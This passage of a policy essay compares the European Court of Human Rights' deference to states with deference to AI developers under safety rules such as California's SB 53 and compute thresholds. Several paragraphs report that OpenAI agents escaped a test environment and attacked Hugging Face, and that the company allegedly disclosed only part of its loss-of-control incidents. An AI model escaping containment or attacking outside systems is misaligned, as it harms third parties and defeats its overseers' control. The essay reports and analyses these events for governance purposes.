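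History may explain some of the difference. In its early years the Inter-American Court dealt with military dictatorships, whose decisions had no democratic legitimacy to respect. It has since developed "control of conventionality", under which national courts must set aside laws that conflict with the convention as the Inter-American Court interprets it. Barreiros (2014), in *Emerging Voices*, thinks the contrast between this doctrine and the margin best sums up how the two courts differ. Scholars disagree about whether the Inter-American Court should move closer to the European Court's approach. *A margin for the margin of appreciation* argues that it could adopt the margin on the basis that states have the first responsibility for protecting rights, while Bertot Triana (2024) warns of the risks.

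The experience of the Committee and the Inter-American Court gives only mixed support to the claim that deference keeps states cooperating. France had done nothing to carry out the Committee's findings in the Sikh cases when McGoldrick wrote, but the Committee's views are not legally binding, so its strictness may not be the reason. The Inter-American Court gave Chile no margin in 2001 when it condemned a ban on the film *The Last Temptation of Christ* and told the country to change its constitution, and Chile did so.

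## Deference to good procedure, and states that ask for more of it

The European Court of Human Rights can also defer to a state because the state's parliament and courts took a right seriously before they restricted it. In this approach, which lawyers call process-based review, the judges ask how carefully the national authorities reached a decision before, or instead of, asking whether the decision was correct. Careful national procedure has become a common reason for deference since about 2010, and governments have asked for more such deference.

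### A ban on political advertising

In 2005 Animal Defenders International, a London campaign group, wanted to run a television advertisement about the treatment of primates. The advertisement showed a girl chained in an animal's cage, then a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that cleared advertisements for British broadcasters refused it. The Communications Act 2003 banned paid political advertising on television and radio, and the ban covered campaigns on social issues as well as elections.

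The group had a strong precedent in the Court's unanimous 2001 ruling against Switzerland, where a similar ban had kept an animal protection group's advertisement about pig farming off television. Because of that ruling, the British government told Parliament that it could not declare its bill compatible with the Convention. Several bodies, including Parliament's human rights committee and the Electoral Commission, then considered whether a narrower ban would work. Parliament kept the full ban with support from all the main parties. The High Court and the House of Lords later examined the Strasbourg case law in detail and upheld the ban.

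In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the Grand Chamber held, by nine votes to eight, that Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio was not a violation. It said that when a state defends a general rule, the quality of the parliamentary and judicial review behind it is "of particular importance", including in deciding how wide the margin of appreciation should be. The majority gave considerable weight to the British reviews. It also considered that the ban was meant to stop wealthy groups from buying influence over public debate, that it left the campaigners free to use newspapers and the internet, and that European states had no common approach to such advertising.

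Poor procedure can count against a state. When the Court ruled against the British ban on voting by convicted prisoners in *Hirst v. United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), it saw no evidence that Parliament had ever weighed the competing interests. In 2011 the House of Commons debated the ban and voted 234 to 22 to keep it. The Court found another violation in 2014, so the later debate was not enough.

The Court applies a similar rule to the decisions of national judges. Princess Caroline of Monaco complained that German courts had let a magazine publish a photograph of her on a skiing holiday. The German courts had weighed her privacy against press freedom, using criteria that the Strasbourg Court had set in an earlier case. In 2012 the Grand Chamber ruled against her, holding that it would need "strong reasons" to replace the German courts' view with its own.

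### Wrong results and staged procedure

Process-based review has two main advantages. A parliament or court that has studied a right closely is more likely to respect it, and the prospect of deference gives national authorities a reason to study it. Most disputes about rights never reach Strasbourg, so better national decisions could protect more people than stricter judgments from the Court.

But careful people can reach the wrong answer. Five of the dissenting judges in *Animal Defenders* argued that a legislature may debate a subject repeatedly and still violate the Convention, and that its debates should not widen the margin. They saw little difference between the British ban and the Swiss one. If the main difference was how thoroughly Parliament had discussed the ban, then two groups with much the same advertisement had different rights because of that discussion.

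The agreement between the British parties is also weaker evidence than it looks. Parties could still reach viewers through free party political broadcasts, which the ban exempted, but campaign groups had no equivalent. The legislators who voted for the ban therefore had little to lose from it. This resembles Benvenisti's objection to deference, that a thorough political process may still neglect people outside it.

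A government that knows the Court gives credit for hearings and expert reports can also arrange them for show after it has decided, and judges who rely on the written record may not notice. Robert Spano, a former president of the Court, has defended process-based review but ties it to the rule of law, because a judgment from a court that the government controls is no evidence that anyone weighed the right at stake.

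One safeguard is to check whether the procedure could have changed the outcome for the person affected. Denmark's parliament had debated a law that made some refugees wait three years before their families could join them. In *M.A. v. Denmark* (2021) the Court repeated that it needed strong reasons to overrule national courts that had weighed the interests properly. It still ruled for a Syrian man whose wife could not join him, largely because the law gave officials almost no room to consider his circumstances.

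A supervisor of AI developers could use the same kind of review, asking whether a company ran suitable tests, consulted outsiders and answered its own staff's objections before it judged its safeguards adequate. This would take less technical capacity than repeating every test. However, the British advertising ban went through a public debate, and independent courts could have ruled against it. A company's safety committee usually meets in private and may report to the executives who want to release the model. Such a committee could fake a careful procedure much more easily, and outsiders would find it harder to tell.

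### Brighton and Protocol 15

The prisoner voting dispute had made the Court unpopular in the British Parliament. In April 2012 the United Kingdom was chairing the Council of Europe, to which all the Convention states belong, and it hosted a conference in Brighton on the Court's future. The 47 member states agreed there to write the margin of appreciation into the Convention.

They did so in 2013 by adopting Protocol 15, an amending treaty that took effect only in 2021 because every member state had to ratify it. It added a sentence to the Convention's preamble stating that states have the "primary responsibility" for securing rights and "enjoy a margin of appreciation", subject to the Court's supervision. The Court had been using both ideas since *Handyside*, and the new sentence does not specify how wide the margin should be. It therefore had little legal effect, but the states used it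 to tell the judges what they wanted them to emphasise.

The judges did refer to the margin and to subsidiarity more often after the reform process began in 2010, and these references peaked in 2014 and 2015, according to the CDDH's *Preliminary draft text for the outcome document* (2026), prepared for the Council of Europe's steering committee on human rights. The peak came at least six years before Protocol 15 took effect, so if the states influenced the Court's language, they did it through a political signal and the prospect of the amendment.

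### Did the Court become more lenient?

A count of references to the margin can rise even if the Court's rulings don't change. In *M.A. v. Denmark*, for example, the Court mentioned the margin and still ruled against the state. The count may also rise because governments cite the margin more often in their arguments and the Court responds. Mikael Rask Madsen, who studies international courts, examined the case law after Brighton in *Rebalancing European Human Rights* (2018) and concluded that the Court had moved towards giving national authorities more room.

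In *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (2020), Øyvind Stiansen and Erik Voeten analysed the Court's judgments statistically and found that it had become more restrained towards consolidated democracies, the group that included its most influential critics.

A fall in the overall rate of violations could have many causes, and comparing groups of states helps narrow them down. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of judgments finding a violation fell from 60 to 50 per cent for established democracies but stayed at 90 per cent for other states. A general change in how the Court selected its cases would probably have affected both groups, so the fall would need an explanation specific to the democracies. The Court might have become more lenient towards them, but they might also have improved their laws, or the complaints against them might have become weaker.

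Laurence Helfer and Voeten used another method in *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?* (2020). Because the Court rarely admits to overturning a precedent in a state's favour, they read all the separate opinions in Grand Chamber judgments from 1999 to 2018, looking for judges who accused the majority of doing so tacitly. The dissenters in *Animal Defenders* made this accusation when they compared the British and Swiss bans. Such accusations became significantly more common in the second half of the period. Alec Stone Sweet, Wayne Sandholtz and Mads Andenas replied that dissenting opinions are poor evidence of what the majority did, since judges who lose a vote have reason to portray the result as a break with the past.

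The studies use different methods but reach similar conclusions, so the Court probably did move somewhat towards restraint. They offer weaker evidence that Brighton caused the change, because the Court also gained new judges and changed how it filtered complaints in these years. *Animal Defenders* was decided by one vote.

### From the letter of nine to Chişinău

The next campaign concerned migration. In May 2025 nine governments, led by Italy and Denmark, published an open letter that questioned the Court's case law. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure* quotes their complaint that the Court had placed "too many limits" on states' power to decide whom to expel. Poland, Latvia and Lithuania signed the letter while defending themselves before the Grand Chamber in cases about migrants they had sent back to Belarus.

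In December 2025, 27 states issued a sharper joint statement calling for a more restrictive application of the ban on ill-treatment and the right to family life. By then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Alain Berset, had brought the dispute into the organisation's own procedures. The steering committee drafted a text, and on 15 May 2026 all 46 member states adopted the Chişinău Declaration.

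The Declaration is not binding. In the official text, reproduced in EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation in immigration and asylum*, the states describe national authorities as in principle "better placed than an international court to evaluate local needs and conditions". Once those authorities have weighed the interests using the Court's criteria, the Court would need "strong reasons to substitute its view" for theirs. If it does overrule them, the states want it to explain its reasons fully and show that it understands the national legal system.

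These phrases and the conditions attached to them come from the Court's judgments. A government gets the benefit of "strong reasons" only if its courts have applied the Strasbourg criteria. The states also acknowledged that process-based review "depends upon domestic courts articulating clearly" how they applied the Convention to the facts. A government that took this passage seriously would have to give its judges the time and freedom to explain their rulings properly.

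Elsewhere the states went beyond who should decide and declared that the minimum severity for inhuman or degrading treatment must remain "high and constant", although the Court had held in *Selmouni* that it could reclassify ill-treatment as standards rose. They also wrote that poor healthcare in the receiving country should prevent a migrant's expulsion only in "very exceptional circumstances". Both passages concern an absolute right, on which the Court leaves states virtually no margin.

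### Dialogue or pressure

Supporters regard the Declaration as a normal part of a treaty system, in which the states that make a treaty may also say how they understand it. In a comment under Verfassungsblog's *Crossing a Line in Plain Sight* (2026), the international lawyer André de Hoogh points to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which interpreters must take account of later agreements between all the parties. On this view, the Court has to consider the Declaration alongside other evidence when it interprets its own Convention, but does not have to follow it.

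The Court's president has given this view some support. The CDDH quotes him as saying that the Court had been "receptive to the messages" in earlier declarations and that these had generally helped the system. But he added that its judicial role required the absence of "any kind of political pressure".

Thym (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, offers a pragmatic defence. He describes much of the declaration as a "best of" the Court's statements on states' power to control migration. It left earlier judgments standing, and he thinks a limited adjustment might avert a worse confrontation, such as a British withdrawal from the Convention. But he thinks only the Court should define inhuman treatment, although national courts may assess the facts.

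Lina Sophie Möller's Verfassungsblog article argues that the states overstepped, however polite their language was. Earlier declarations dealt mainly with the Court's procedures, its caseload and its relations with national courts, but this one set out what particular rights should mean. The drafters also used the case law selectively. To support a wide margin on national security, they cited *Gaspar v. Russia*, in which the Court immediately qualified that principle and went on to find a violation.

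Möller's reply to de Hoogh concerns who is harmed when the parties agree to reinterpret a treaty. States can agree to relax the promises they exchange in an ordinary treaty, but in a human rights treaty they promise to protect individuals, who take no part in the negotiations. Möller cites an opinion by Judge Spano, who saw a fundamental difference between states agreeing to expand rights and agreeing to restrict them. AI developers that jointly asked for a looser reading of "severe risk" would face the same objection.

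The process also gives critics reason for suspicion. Gauci, in *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration*, summarises a panel of lawyers and academics who found it rushed and largely closed to outsiders. By contrast, when states negotiated a similar declaration in Copenhagen in 2018, the Court openly challenged parts of the draft. Gauci reports a concern that governments now want to use the margin to protect themselves from outside scrutiny. On the day they adopted the Declaration, ministers also welcomed an extra meeting each autumn with the Court's president to discuss developments in its case law, according to the Committee of Ministers' *Volume of Decisions* (2026). No migrant will attend the meeting, although the decision affirms the Court's independence.

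The need for unanimity restrained the states that wanted the most. Möller notes that the final text dropped the draft's explicit references to the pending cases about Belarus and a passage that would have made the Court's development of rights a subject for political dialogue. The two readings are therefore partly compatible, since the states used a recognised channel and respected its forms, and many did so to change the outcome of future cases. Thym expected the judgments on Belarus to be an early test of whether they would succeed.

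### The judgments of 24 November 2026

In 2021 Belarus began helping, and in some cases forcing, migrants to cross into Poland, Latvia and Lithuania. The three countries sent many of them back without examining their requests for protection, a practice known as pushback. Migrants from Afghanistan, Iraq and Cuba complained to the Court that this had exposed them to ill-treatment in Belarus and to the danger of being sent on to the countries they had fled.

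The governments replied that Belarus was using migration as a weapon, which they called "instrumentalisation". Seven other states intervened in general support. Denmark told the Court that a migrant was an individual with rights but also "a hybrid weapon employed by the attacking state", according to Border Criminologies' *Legitimising migrant 'instrumentalisation'* (2026), an article by lawyers whose organisation had intervened in the Lithuanian case.

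The Grand Chamber accepted much of the states' account. *On Instrumentalizing Migration* (Heri, 2026) reports that the judges distinguished these events from earlier mass arrivals because Belarus had orchestrated them for political ends. They considered this an attempt to "exploit the Convention" against the states bound by it. They held that the Convention gives nobody a free-standing right to enter a member state, and that states may restrict entry or close their borders completely. Sending someone back to a country that instrumentalises migration does not in itself violate the ban on ill-treatment.

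The judges also set limits. Article 3 remained absolute "even in the most difficult circumstances", and border guards still had to identify people at particular risk. Pozirk's *European court orders Poland, Latvia and Lithuania to compensate migrants over pushbacks* (2026) describes two protected groups. The first is people with evident vulnerabilities, such as age, ill health or disability. The second is people who can give specific reasons to think they would face severe ill-treatment or an immediate danger to their lives if sent back. People in the second group have to prove their claim, although the Court acknowledged that evidence is hard to gather at a border.

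The Court unanimously found that Poland violated Article 3 by returning one Afghan man to Belarus on 20 October 2021, according to its summary, *A.R. and Others v. Poland, H.M.M. and Others v. Latvia* (2026). He fell within the second category because the Court had issued an interim measure, an urgent order forbidding his removal, which was still in force when Poland sent him back. Poland had also denied the applicants' lawyers access to them. But the Court limited Poland's responsibility for people whom its guards had only stopped from crossing, because it considered the guards' conduct passive and non-coercive. Four judges dissented on that point, according to *A Passive Trap* (Zaruchas, 2026).

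In the Latvian case, the Court held unanimously that Latvia had violated Article 3 by returning Kurdish children from Iraq and the close relatives accompanying them, but not by returning the other adults. It also ruled against Latvia over conditions in the border area in August 2021 and over the detention of four children who could not challenge it.

Lithuania had repeatedly returned four Cubans in March and April 2022. The Court found no violation of Article 3, because the four Cubans did not fit either category. It did find that Lithuania had violated their right to liberty by holding them for six months in closed centres without individual detention orders, prompt reasons or a way to contest their detention. Heri notes that Lithuania granted all four refugee status in 2023. Under the Court's test, the earlier returns were still lawful under Article 3, even though Lithuania had not examined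 their claims first.

Poland must pay €25,000 in damages, Latvia €97,500 and Lithuania €60,000, for a total of €182,500. Poland's deputy minister responsible for migration still welcomed the rulings as a victory, according to Notes From Poland's *Poland, Lithuania and Latvia violated rights of migrants sent back to Belarus* (2026).

The Court defines instrumentalisation more narrowly than the definition the states adopted at Chişinău. The states' definition covers a hostile state "or other actor" that facilitates, encourages or exploits migration, even if the aim is only "exerting pressure". The Court's covers only a state that facilitates movement to the border in order to destabilise its neighbour or the wider region. The movement must also be "liable to put at risk essential functions" of the neighbouring state, such as keeping order or protecting human rights. A government that let 200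 people through to gain an advantage in trade talks would probably meet the states' definition but not the Court's.

A narrower definition protects people only if the judges apply all of it. The lawyers writing for Border Criminologies object that the Court accepted that instrumentalisation had taken place without assessing whether the arrivals endangered security or public order. They add that pushbacks usually leave no record and have no independent witnesses, which makes the burden of proof especially heavy. Schmalz (2026), in *Nur ausnahmsweise statt absolut*, writes that people at Europe's external borders can now obtain protection only if they are visibly vulnerable or have very good legal training and support. She calls the Court's restrictive reading doctrinally questionable and expects disastrous consequences.

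Good procedure cannot explain how much the states won. At Chişinău they had asked for deference to national authorities that had weighed a person's rights, but here the border guards had returned people without examining their requests. The Court kept the right against ill-treatment absolute and gave the states no formal margin of appreciation over it, but it narrowed what the right requires at a border under this kind of pressure. That gave the states some of what a margin would have given them.

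It is hard to tell how much the Declaration contributed. The judgments came six months after it and adopted the states' central concept. But the Court had heard the three cases in February 2025, before the letter of nine. In 2020 it had also ruled for Spain over the immediate return of two men who had climbed the border fences at Melilla, and that ruling rested partly on the men's own conduct. The judges might have reached the same results even if the 46 states had never met in Chişinău.

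## What developers and states know that a common rule misses

Deference makes most sense when the party receiving it knows something the supervisor doesn't. In *Handyside*, the European Court of Human Rights deferred to English judges partly because they were better placed to know what British morals required. Developers can make a similar claim about their models, and much of it is true. But a safety standard leaves several decisions open, and knowing a model well helps far more with some than with others.

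### What a developer knows about its model

Developers publish only some of their test results. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

A test result also means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the testers tried. Elicitation means bringing out abilities that a model has but doesn't show at first, for example by giving it tools, better prompts or further training. Suppose a model solves 2 of 20 laboratory problems when testers just ask it, and 15 after the company's engineers have worked on it for a month. An outsider with one afternoon would report the score of 2. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Principles to Rules* that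 the best elicitation methods differ between models, sometimes greatly, so a developer's own staff are uniquely placed to find them.

The developer also knows how well its safeguards perform, such as how often its filters miss a dangerous request. It can see what customers do with a model on its own service, but not what people do with weights it has published.

A developer knows much less about the outside world than about its own model. Suppose its tests show that a model raises a determined amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If ten people are trying, the expected number of successes is 0.1. If a thousand are trying, it is 10. An intelligence agency may have some idea how many people are trying, but the developer probably has none. A company that bases its threshold on expected harm, as the Seoul commitments allow, therefore needs an estimate of that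 number, which its own tests can't supply.

### The case for principles over rules

Schuett and colleagues make the knowledge argument most fully. A regulator can give developers a principle, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level, or a rule, such as following a particular test protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but take more work to enforce.

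The chapter applies this choice to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper, including model testing, security and data audits. Schuett and colleagues concluded that requirements for most of these practices should stay fairly abstract for now, even in voluntary standards. On safety frameworks, they judged that legislators, regulators and standards bodies lacked the expertise and private information to write detailed requirements.

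Their proposal would still give regulators access to information, the power to correct bad practices and, in some cases, staff permanently based in developers' offices. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Governments would also urgently need to build their own expertise.

### Seven assumptions, two years on

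Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of the seven assumptions behind the recommendations is wrong.

They assumed that the risks were poorly understood and changing quickly. The risks still change quickly, but people understand some of them better than they did in 2024. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that models have since exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A regulator can now base rules about cyberattacks on real cases, but it has none for an AI-assisted pandemic.

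They also assumed that many safety practices were still at an early stage. This was least true of reporting, since they already thought a regulator could list the information it wanted. Judging how far AI has sped up AI research is still at an early stage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

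The third assumption, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, is only partly right. Developers pay well, employ many leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. OpenAI, for example, developed a widely used method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. But Schuett and colleagues themselves credit METR, a nonprofit, with first developing the kind of policy that became the safety framework.

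The fourth is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, because competition pushes them to spend too little on safety. A company can know exactly how dangerous its model is and still prefer a lenient reading of the standard.

The fifth assumption is that regulators lack expertise and information. This problem is less severe than it was, at least in Europe, where the AI Office can now demand documents and test models. Experts also move into both government and AI developers. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, Michael Chen now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI.

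Schuett and colleagues' sixth assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. The whole proposal depends on this, but regulators have had little chance to test it. California does not expressly empower any official to reject a weak framework, and the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months. METR's difficulty with Anthropic's evidence suggests that judging a company's practices can be hard even with good access.

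The last assumption is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and rich. This still fits companies above California's $500 million revenue threshold, but it would fit less well if lawmakers covered smaller ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a threshold of 10^25 operations could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge.

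The reasons for letting developers choose their own methods therefore still mostly hold, but it is doubtful whether anyone can check the results. If regulators can't, developers' superior knowledge is as much a reason to worry as to defer to them, and crude rules may be safer than principles that nobody can apply. Nuclear regulators in the United States began with concrete rules and moved towards principles later, while Schuett and colleagues recommend the reverse order for AI.

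### When a proxy stops tracking the danger

A rule-maker who can't measure danger directly has to use a proxy, something measurable that usually goes with it. The threshold of 10^26 training operations is one. More computing power has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the number of operations before it has a finished model to test. According to Maldonado, the Biden administration first used the figure in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025.

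Computing power becomes a weaker proxy as developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less of it. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, a 27-fold reduction. The 2026 model would be just as dangerous but would fall below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

A developer can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and gives it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. Reasoning models can stay under it too, because they do much of their computing when they answer a question, and a count of training operations leaves that out.

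A fixed threshold can become too broad as well. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models could be unremarkable by then, while a more efficient and more dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

### Which models fall below 10^26

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Four days earlier, Sacks had put leading models at roughly 10^27. Both figures could be right if a few models are much larger than the rest, but outsiders had no way to tell.

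Whether those Claude models fall outside California's law depends on which stages of training count towards its threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning counts, as fine-tuning does. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26. Anthropic's figure also includes the later stages, so it can be compared with the threshold, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore seem to fall below California's threshold.

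Anthropic could still be subject to the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* defines the companies covered as those with at least one frontier model. Kaplan's "most" allows for larger models, and a commenter under the LessWrong post thought the disclosure was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models being above the threshold. If they are, Anthropic still needs a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the law requires a published report only when a developer releases one of those. The smaller Claude models are exempt from both requirements, however capable they are, unless Anthropic includes them voluntarily.

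New York and Illinois use the same threshold as California, so the same models are probably not covered there either. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is well above the EU's threshold. Distilled models are another gap. New York's law originally covered them, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision.

Lawmakers had some warning that efficient models could fall below the 10^26 threshold, which the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in October 2025. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, an earlier version covered models below the threshold and let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed both provisions. Instead, a state department must advise the Legislature each year, starting in 2027. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, and the AI Act lists more efficient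 algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so.

The compute threshold failed partly because developers had information that lawmakers lacked. Letting each company decide whether the law covers its models would not have solved that problem, but requiring companies to disclose training compute would have revealed it sooner. The EU can also use developers' knowledge without giving them the final decision, because its threshold creates only a presumption, which developers can rebut with evidence about their models.

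Developers may also be able to suggest better proxies. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss improves when a company trains more efficiently, so it reflects gains that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different capabilities. Maldonado proposes that a federal centre define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly, which avoids this problem but depends on good tests.

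### Trust but verify

Precise rules go out of date quickly, which is also an argument for SB 53's lighter approach. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". SB 53 is meant to ease it, because the evidence companies disclose can help the state write better rules later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach under the motto "trust but verify".

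California has so far trusted developers more than it has checked them. Its law requires no independent audit and, as the California Assembly's analysis notes, sets no particular standards for safety plans. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law requires developers to report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, which is another proxy that can miss a serious warning. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI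 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Developers could share much of what they know with a supervisor without making it public. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason to withhold the evidence from publication, but not from a public body that can protect secrets. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its own risk teams have. Skill at elicitation is harder to share, because it comes from working with a particular model.

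### What governments know about their own countries

Governments may also want latitude under a common standard because they know local conditions. Some of that knowledge helps in judging how dangerous a model is. For example, a model that can break into one type of control system for water pumps is a greater threat to a country that relies on those pumps than to one whose engineers still turn the valves by hand. The more exposed country therefore has a reason to demand extra safeguards. But the other country's lower exposure is almost no help in deciding whether a developer should sell the model worldwide.

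A government with plenty of hospital beds would be unwise to classify a model as safer because of them, even though emergency capacity affects how many people would die after an attack and could in principle enter an estimate of expected harm. A pandemic could fill the beds within weeks, and the virus would also reach countries that had fewer. Knowledge of emergency capacity is much more useful for planning a response, such as deciding which vaccines to stockpile, which hospitals to disconnect from a compromised network, and whom to warn. This is one reason governments might want reports of serious incidents within their borders, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many will.

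Legal tradition affects how a country enforces a safety standard but has almost no bearing on the risk itself. One country may rely on an agency that issues fines and another on lawsuits or criminal penalties, but a model's ability to help someone make a virus is the same in both. Local knowledge matters more for laws on everyday uses of AI. Maldonado notes that rules in Colorado and Illinois on harms such as discrimination apply to how people use a system, not how developers build it.

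Sometimes local people will discover a danger that developers have missed. Testers in Iceland, for example, might find that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Icelandic. Anyone can translate a request, so the danger exists wherever people use the model. Iceland should report the problem to everyone, and it would gain little from its own definition of severe risk.

Countries may also disagree about how much risk to accept for the benefits of AI. That is a difference in values, which better knowledge of local conditions does not settle.

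### Which decisions the knowledge argument supports

A developer that knows its model well has no special authority over what "severe" means. Its engineers can measure what the model does, but their results don't show whether the threshold should be 50 deaths or several thousand.

The argument partly supports giving developers latitude over thresholds. Developers should supply the technical evidence and may be the best people to propose a figure. But a threshold also determines how much risk other people have to bear, and developers are no more expert on that question than anyone else.

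Support is much stronger for letting the developer judge first whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, because nobody else has tested the model as thoroughly. A supervisor can then examine the test results and ask how hard the developer tried to bring out dangerous abilities.

The case for latitude is strongest for the choice of safeguards, because the right ones depend on the model and the methods change quickly. A rule that required one filtering technique could discourage companies from finding a better one. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards bodies instead set an objective, such as how well a model must resist users' attempts to get around its restrictions, and let developers decide how to meet it.

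A developer will often be the first to learn that a threshold is out of date, so it should be free to tighten its framework immediately. If it wants to loosen the framework, it can show its evidence to a supervisor before the change takes effect.

Latitude granted to developers because they know more should also shrink as others catch up. Schuett and colleagues expected regulation to become more rule-based as good practices emerged and regulators gained expertise. A standard that grants latitude for this reason therefore needs to set a date to review that latitude.

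## Self-interest, legitimacy and harm to outsiders

The case for the European Court of Human Rights deferring to a state rests partly on the state's superior knowledge. It also depends on the state answering to the people its decision affects, having no stake in a lax reading, causing harm mostly within its own borders, being able to correct its mistakes, and facing an independent body that can overrule it. The Court doesn't apply these conditions as a formal test, and some states before it don't meet all of them. But the Court's cases give little support for deferring to a party that fails to meet most of them.

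Frontier developers are not accountable to the public, they benefit from interpreting a safety standard loosely, and their mistakes can harm people in other countries. Governments applying a common AI standard are more accountable, at least to their own voters, but competition also gives them a reason to interpret it loosely, and their mistakes can harm people worldwide. Developers and governments can both correct a mistake while a model is still on a company's servers, but not once someone has copied its weights or used it to start an epidemic. Outside bodies can overrule both, but the bodies that supervise developers are new, and few people have a right to ask them to act.

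### Answering to the people affected

Voters can remove a government that restricts their rights, and in Ireland they voted on abortion itself. A developer's directors answer to its owners instead, though some companies have tried to soften this. OpenAI's business, for example, is a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation, and its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. But the public does not elect the board of either the business or the foundation.

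A better reply is that elected legislators chose to give developers their latitude. California's legislature defined catastrophic risk and left the thresholds to the companies, so a company that sets one is using authority that legislators gave it and could take back. However, the industry helped shape that choice. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 and that legislators traded away its liability provisions. CSIS recounts that the first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation of models, but that this requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. California's legislators also represent only Californians, whereas a model trained there could harm people anywhere.

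A government that interprets a common standard has a milder version of this problem, because it is accountable to its own voters but not to foreigners. Benvenisti thought the democratic argument for deference left out foreigners, among other groups.

### What a developer gains from a lax reading

A government defending its law in Strasbourg wants to win, so the Court can't expect it to be neutral. But national judges have usually reviewed the decision first, and the London judges who upheld Richard Handyside's conviction gained nothing from his £50 fine. A developer, by contrast, decides whether its own model is safe enough to sell and earns the revenue from selling it. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration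 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Developers' defenders reply that other pressures offset the profit motive, and there is some evidence that concern for reputation does. According to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days in July. OpenAI then announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, described the company's request for a stricter SB 53 as a break with the assumption that all companies prefer fewer regulations. But a large company may expect new rules to burden its smaller rivals more, so reputation may not have been OpenAI's only motive. The improvements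 also came only after its agents had broken into another company.

Reputation depends on what outsiders know. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public could judge the company on only about a third of those incidents. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

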